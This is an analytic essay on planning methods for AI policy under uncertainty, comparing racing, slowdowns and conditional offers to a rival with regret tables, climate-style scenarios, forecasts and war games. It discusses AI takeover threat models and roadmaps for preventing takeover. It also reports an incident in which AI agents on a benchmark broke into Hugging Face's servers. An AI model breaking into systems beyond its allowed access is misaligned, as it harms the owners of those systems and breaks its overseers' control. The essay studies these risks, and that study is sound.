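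In roughly two of the exercises, the governments limited computing power but didn't make research transparent, and after a few years they had made little progress on alignment. A new administration then lifted the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Like Professor Procrastinate, the first government had started something that needed years of follow-through, but in this case its successor failed to follow through.

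## Methods that keep uncertainties and choices apart

A president who begins a slowdown can't decide whether the next president will continue it, but planners can list that decision as an uncertainty and test the slowdown against it. In the XLRM framework, which came out of RAND, planners make four lists before they compare options. X is for uncertainties, such as the next president's decision, and L is for levers, meaning the user's options. R is for the relationships that turn an option and a set of conditions into results, and M is for the measures by which the user judges those results. DSS-DMDU's *Glossary* calls the measures "metrics".

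An order to pause is a lever, and alignment difficulty is an uncertainty. "Companies align their systems in time" is a result, so it should follow from the relationships and not be listed as a lever or an uncertainty.

### A river with 24,000 futures

The four lists feed into a method called Robust Decision Making. Analysts use a computer model to test each strategy in a huge number of plausible futures, instead of trying to predict the right one (Lempert, 2019, *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*). They look for the conditions in which each strategy fails, then compare the trade-offs between strategies. They can also design a better strategy and test it in the same futures.

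Lempert (2016) summarises how a RAND team led by David Groves applied this to the Colorado River in 2013. The team's uncertainties included the river's future flow, several projections of demand for water, and the "behavior of future decision makers". Its levers were the existing management plan and hundreds of other options, which it combined into strategies for acting, monitoring the river and responding. It used the client's simulation of the river for the relationships. It tested the strategies in 24,000 futures and judged the results by 26 measures covering the environment, the economy, water supply, energy and recreation.

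The scenarios come near the end of this process. Analysts test the options first and then look for a pattern in the failures, whereas a team using the two-by-two method chooses its axes before testing. A plan might fail in most futures where the river's flow drops by a tenth while demand grows, and in almost no others. Officials would then discuss that pair of conditions as a scenario. The user's own option can't become an axis, because the analysts search only among the uncertainties.

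The results depend on how good the model is. The Colorado team had a detailed simulation of a physical system, but nobody has anything comparable for how an American slowdown would affect Chinese policy, so all 24,000 runs might just reflect one modeller's guess. Analysts also have to decide what counts as doing well across many futures. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance framework and software for understanding and achieving system robustness*, point out that there are so many measures of robustness and ways to generate scenarios that it is hard to know which to use.

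### Climate policy on its own axis

Climate researchers have a design that makes it harder to hide emissions cuts in a baseline, the problem Pielke and his colleagues complained about. It describes the future along three dimensions:

- **Socioeconomic pathways** cover things like population, economic growth and technology, without any climate policy.
- **Forcing levels** state how strongly greenhouse gases and other influences will be heating the planet in 2100, in watts per square metre. A level of 2.6 requires deep emissions cuts, while 8.5 is very high.
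- **Policy assumptions** cover the goals of climate policy, the measures governments use, and the obstacles they meet.

A modelling team picks a pathway and works out what happens without climate policy. It then adds a forcing level and a set of policy assumptions and runs the model again. The pathway is the same in both runs, so any difference between the results comes from the policy. The team can also hold the pathway and the forcing level fixed and change only the policy assumptions, say from worldwide cooperation to separate national policies, with some countries never taking part. Such fragmented policy usually costs more, and it can make the strictest targets impossible to meet.

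The forcing level already acts as a target for emissions, so researchers use a reduced version of the policy assumptions that omits that target.

The IPCC's 2021 report on climate science used five combinations of pathway and forcing level, with names such as SSP1-2.6. These names don't include the policy assumptions, so readers have to look elsewhere to learn which countries are assumed to cut emissions, and how.

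Researchers sort policies by motive. If a government would require more renewable energy anyway, to depend less on imported fuel, the requirement belongs in the pathway. If it would tighten the requirement only because of climate change, the tightening belongs with the policy assumptions. In an AI scenario, the same test would put American limits on chip exports in the background if they are meant to hold back a rival. It would put a cap on training runs among the policies if the cap is meant to keep AI under control. Many laws have several purposes, though, and researchers judge those case by case.

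### Forecasts that begin with "if"

A user who doesn't need whole scenarios can ask for a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of a result if the government adopts a certain policy. The question has to specify a definite result and a date, and describe the policy precisely enough for people to agree later on whether the government adopted it. The same forecasters then estimate the probability of the result with and without the policy.

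Lifland's odds for each plan in AI 2040 are forecasts of this kind. Kokotajlo makes a narrower one in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He estimates that the leading companies use perhaps half their computing power for research and training. If the government made them use 20% for those and 80% for serving customers, he would expect AI progress to slow by something like 25% or 50%. He calls the idea tentative, but an official can weigh it without first guessing whether the government will adopt the rule.

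Forecasters can easily answer the wrong question, because a pause is also evidence about the world in which it happens. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison of racing with Plan A, that if alignment is hard, the chance of catastrophe is 60% from racing and 20% from pausing, and that if alignment is easy, the chances are 4% and 2%. Suppose also that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. Governments mostly pause when they see alarming signs, so they pause 80% of the time if alignment is hard and 20% if it is easy.

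Four in five pauses then happen in worlds where alignment is hard. As a result, the chance of catastrophe is 16.4% in worlds where the government pauses and 15.2% in worlds where it races, even though pausing lowers the risk whether alignment is hard or easy. A forecaster who reports these figures answers the literal question correctly but makes racing look slightly safer. A government that has seen no signs of whether alignment is hard faces an 11% risk if it pauses and 32% if it races. To get the last two figures, the planners could ask about hard and easy alignment separately, or ask the forecasters to imagine that the government decides by tossing a coin.

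Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. The government will either adopt the policy or not, so one of the two forecasts can never be compared with an outcome.

### Games in which the players choose

In a simulation game, players make the decisions, so nobody has to forecast them. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) reports on 43 games of Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024 and lasting almost 200 hours in total. The usual game has four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. On each turn, a team picks up to two policy actions and divides up its AI research effort without knowing what the other teams are doing. It can keep the actions, the research split or both secret. A facilitator then works out the results of everyone's moves together.

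In one game, AI technology advances through fixed levels. When a team builds the most advanced AI, whether it is safe usually depends on a dice roll. This keeps the players' choices separate from what nobody can choose, much as planners would want.

The games are most useful as evidence about how other actors respond. In the few games where the teams agreed to slow down or develop advanced AI jointly, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply or try to cheat. Cheating was harder if the teams had put more effort into verification. Usually at least one team with substantial AI research tried to cheat. The runner-up also often attacked the leader near the end of the game to stop it from finishing first. Real ministers have more to lose than players, so they might cheat less, but a planner who assumes a signed agreement will hold should at least explain why.

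In the AI Futures Project's own war games, by contrast, Kokotajlo says the US and China have quite often agreed to a drastic shutdown, though not in most games, and usually too late, after a superintelligent AI had gone rogue. A planner could add this as a response rule under which a government refuses to slow down before a disaster and agrees to after one.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. The three facilitators also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games, and most players came from circles already interested in AI. Some of the results also follow from the rules. The game is designed so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, so it is unsurprising that governments usually fall behind. The cheating is better evidence, because the players could have complied.

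A game also can't isolate the effect of one decision if players are free to react. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) describes an exercise about a real incident in July 2026, in which AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The exercise tested AI judges, so the players' moves followed a fixed script and nobody could react to a ruling. Otherwise, a different result on the fifth turn might have come from anything an early ruling set off. Planners testing a pause face the same trade-off. A script would let them isolate the pause's effects, but they would lose the other side's response, which is the main reason for playing.

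### Plans matched to conditions

Planners can also sort their options by the conditions each one suits. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who later co-wrote *AI 2040*, sorted lettered plans for preventing an AI takeover by how much political will there was to prevent one. *AI 2040* uses the same letters, but its plans are options for a president. A safety team inside an AI company would have to treat the country's choice of Plan A or Plan C as a condition to work under.

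*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen's advice for a company in a Plan C world. They assume that a responsible company leads its competitors by one to 12 months and that its leaders will accept large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. By default, the company should keep improving its AI until it is capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, then pause and use most of its lead to make the AI trustworthy. With an unusually large lead, it can pause earlier as well. If China's progress comes mainly from leaked American models and methods, the company loses almost none of its lead by slowing down early, because that slows China too. Even with these measures, they think an AI takeover is arguably the most likely outcome.

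One of their assumptions, about whether the company's leaders will accept costly measures, is an outside condition for the safety team but a choice for the chief executive. Political will isn't entirely an outside condition either. The roadmap recommends using AI to develop ways of verifying international agreements and to demonstrate the risks to governments, partly to make Plans A and B more likely.

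Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025) sorts nine policy ideas by how badly AI might disrupt work. The company says the ideas aren't necessarily its own positions.

| Disruption | Policy ideas |
| --- | --- |
| **Almost any level** | Grants for training workers, tax changes that favour retraining, closing corporate tax loopholes, faster permits for data centres and power lines |
| **Moderate, with measurable job losses and falling wages** | Help for displaced workers, taxes on computing power or AI output |
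| **Fast, possibly with dramatic job losses** | National funds that own stakes in AI, value-added taxes, new taxes such as a low-rate tax on business wealth |

Ogilvy would start on the top row at once. The other rows can wait until a government sees signs of which future is arriving. Those signs may come soon, since Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could show which of their three new scenarios is under way, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

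Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports that the three scenarios leave out policy responses, which makes them easier to use for testing policies. But the model behind them also omits the fall in spending when many people lose their incomes. It would therefore understate the value of a programme that supports incomes, since such a programme would also address that fall.

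Disruption also depends partly on what a government does. A tax on computing power could slow job losses, and faster permits for data centres could speed them up, although Anthropic lists permits among the ideas for nearly all scenarios. Anthropic gives no figures for when moderate disruption becomes fast. Some of the ideas also take years to set up, and a government that waits for the fast scenario before buying stakes in AI companies may have to pay far more for them. By June, Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) was calling for institutions to be prepared ahead of disruption.

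### The rival's response rule as an axis

These methods suggest a better version of "race or pause". The government's own choice goes on its list of options, and the uncertainty becomes how the rival would respond to each option instead of what the rival will choose.

Suppose the rival follows one of two rules. A responsive rival slows down if it can verify that the government is slowing down too. An unresponsive rival races whatever happens. Combining these rules with easy and hard alignment gives four states. The government has three options: race, slow down unilaterally, or make a conditional offer, under which it slows down if the rival accepts inspections and also slows down, and otherwise races. All the scores are illustrative.

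| | Easy, responsive | Easy, unresponsive | Hard, responsive | Hard, unresponsive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Race** | 80 | 75 | 30 | 20 |
| **Unilateral slowdown** | 85 | 45 | 65 | 25 |
| **Conditional offer** | 83 | 72 | 63 | 22 |

If the rival is responsive, the slowdown and the offer lead to nearly the same outcome, with both countries slowing down. The offer scores two points less because the negotiations take time. If alignment is easy and the rival is unresponsive, a unilateral slowdown loses the lead, while the offer lowers the score by only a few points because the government resumes racing after the rival refuses. If alignment is hard and the rival is unresponsive, every option turns out badly, since the rival may lose control of its AI whatever the government does.

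Racing no longer wins in every column, as it did when the rival's decision was the axis.

The planners still need evidence about which rule the rival follows. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose to race or pause. The model takes into account the gap between their capabilities, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm uncontrolled superintelligence would cause, and uncertainty about the technology. A rival that is far behind and afraid of losing control of AI has more reason to accept an offer than one that expects to win. The model identifies which combinations of choices would be stable given each side's incentives, but it doesn't predict what a real government will do.

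Kokotajlo reasons about China in a similar way. He thinks its leaders probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side. These views would make them unresponsive for now, but either could change.

A rival should count as responsive only if it is willing to comply and can show what it is doing. If smugglers have brought in chips that the Chinese government can't trace, for example, the government can't prove that it is complying, even if it wants to.

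### Choosing by regret

If the planners can't agree on probabilities for the four states, they can compare regrets. An option's regret in a state is the best score available in that state minus the option's own score. For example, if alignment is hard and the rival is responsive, the best score is 65 and racing scores 30, so racing has a regret of 35.

| | Easy, responsive | Easy, unresponsive | Hard, responsive | Hard, unresponsive | Largest regret |
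| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Race** | 5 | 0 | 35 | 5 | 35 |
| **Unilateral slowdown** | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| **Conditional offer** | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The min-max regret rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the conditional offer. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) cites a 2012 study by Iverson that applied the rule to climate policy. The uncertainties in that study included how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and how to weigh the environment against economic growth.

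The offer is the second-best option in all four states, so a government that knew which state it was in would always choose something else. The offer still wins overall because it is close to the best option in every state.

Other decision rules can give other answers. The max-min rule picks the option with the best worst score, here the unilateral slowdown with 25. This choice depends only on the last column, where the options differ by just five points, and ignores gaps of 30 points or more elsewhere. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes max-min decisions as often too conservative. If the four states are equally likely, the offer averages 60, the slowdown 55 and racing about 51.

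People who do have probabilities should use them, because the regret table doesn't show which option those probabilities favor. For example, someone who is 90% sure that alignment is easy, and who thinks the rival's rule has nothing to do with alignment, should prefer racing to the offer if the chance of a responsive rival is below about 29%.

A single score for each cell also hides disagreements about values. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes Robust Decision Making as a way to analyse several objectives as well as many scenarios. For AI, planners might score the risk of a takeover, the country's security and the economic benefits separately, and let officials decide how to weight them.

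### How the scores decide the result

The offer wins by a wide margin, but changing one number would overturn the result. The offer scores 72 against an unresponsive rival if that rival refuses quickly. If the rival instead negotiates for a year while racing in secret, the offer might score only 40. Its maximum regret would then be 35, the same as for racing, and the unilateral slowdown would have the smallest maximum regret, at 30.

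Racing's score of 30 is also open to question, because it is based on the assumption that if alignment is hard, two racing countries won't stop in time, even if the rival would be willing to. If both governments could see the danger coming and agree to stop late in the race, the score would rise to 60. If the planners make this change as well, racing's largest regret is only 5, and it becomes the recommended option. The war games in which the two countries agreed too late are evidence against a score that high.

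If they raise racing's score but leave the offer at 72, the offer still scores 3 to 5 higher. The recommendation therefore depends heavily on how long a rival could stall and whether a late deal could work. Officials can investigate both, for example by studying past negotiations or running games that start late in a race.

Averaging the four states with equal weight gives the same winners as the regret rule. The offer wins with the original scores, the slowdown wins after the first change, and racing wins after both changes. In this example, the choice between the two rules matters less than the scores.

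A weakness of the regret rule is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the winner. In the version where only the offer's score has changed, the unilateral slowdown wins. Suppose the team then adds the option of sabotaging the rival's AI programme, with scores of 20, 90, 10 and 5. Sabotage loses because its largest regret is 65, but it raises the best score in the second state from 75 to 90, which raises the slowdown's largest regret from 30 to 45. Racing's largest regret stays at 35, so racing now wins, although neither its scores nor the slowdown's have changed. A team that wanted to recommend racing could exploit this by including a reckless option that scores very highly in one state.

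### Where the separation gets difficult

Existing policies are hard to classify. The European Union already charges for many carbon emissions, so a pathway without any climate policy describes a world that no longer exists. Climate researchers can add a minimal package of existing policies to any pathway, but they have to decide whether to include measures scheduled in law but not yet in force, and how strict the policies will stay. For AI, the baseline can go out of date within months. Kokotajlo recalls that the Trump administration went from opposing all AI regulation to ordering a halt to a deployment of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, over fears that people could bypass its safeguards. Planners therefore need to put a date on any baseline of current policy.

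The number of combinations grows quickly here, as it does in morphological analysis. A table of three options against every combination of six uncertainties, each with three possible values, has 2,187 cells. A computer can fill them in if it has a good model, but a group of experts who spend five minutes on each would need about 182 hours. Teams can discard combinations that don't make sense, such as a worldwide carbon market in a world of hostile blocs, but they then build in assumptions about how governments behave, as the Brussels team did.

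Early choices can change later uncertainties, which a table with four fixed columns does not show. During a slowdown, companies may keep building data centres. Kokotajlo warns that if the agreement then collapses, the race could restart with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power, and everything would happen faster. Earlier policies may also have affected the rival's response rule, since he thinks American chip export controls have probably made cooperation with China less likely.

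Schlumberger et al. (2026) describe a method for such cases called Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways. Its users plan initial actions, long-term options, and the signals that would prompt a switch, while trying to keep later choices open. For an AI slowdown, planners could draw up one table for today's decision and another for the year after the slowdown collapses, then use the second to work out how bad a failed slowdown would be when filling in the first.

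Each user also needs a separate table. Roelich and Giesekam (2019), in *Decision making under uncertainty in climate change mitigation*, note that most tools assume a single decision-maker with clear objectives and rarely deal with how several decision-makers interact. In their case study of the British construction industry, they looked at what different actors wanted and had the power to do, and found that interaction between these actors had a crucial influence.

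Chinese planners would list China's own offers as options and how America would respond to them as an uncertainty. Each government might then judge the other unresponsive for not making an offer, when the other is only waiting to receive one. If both also thought alignment was easy, each would conclude from its table that it should race, even though either would have accepted a deal.
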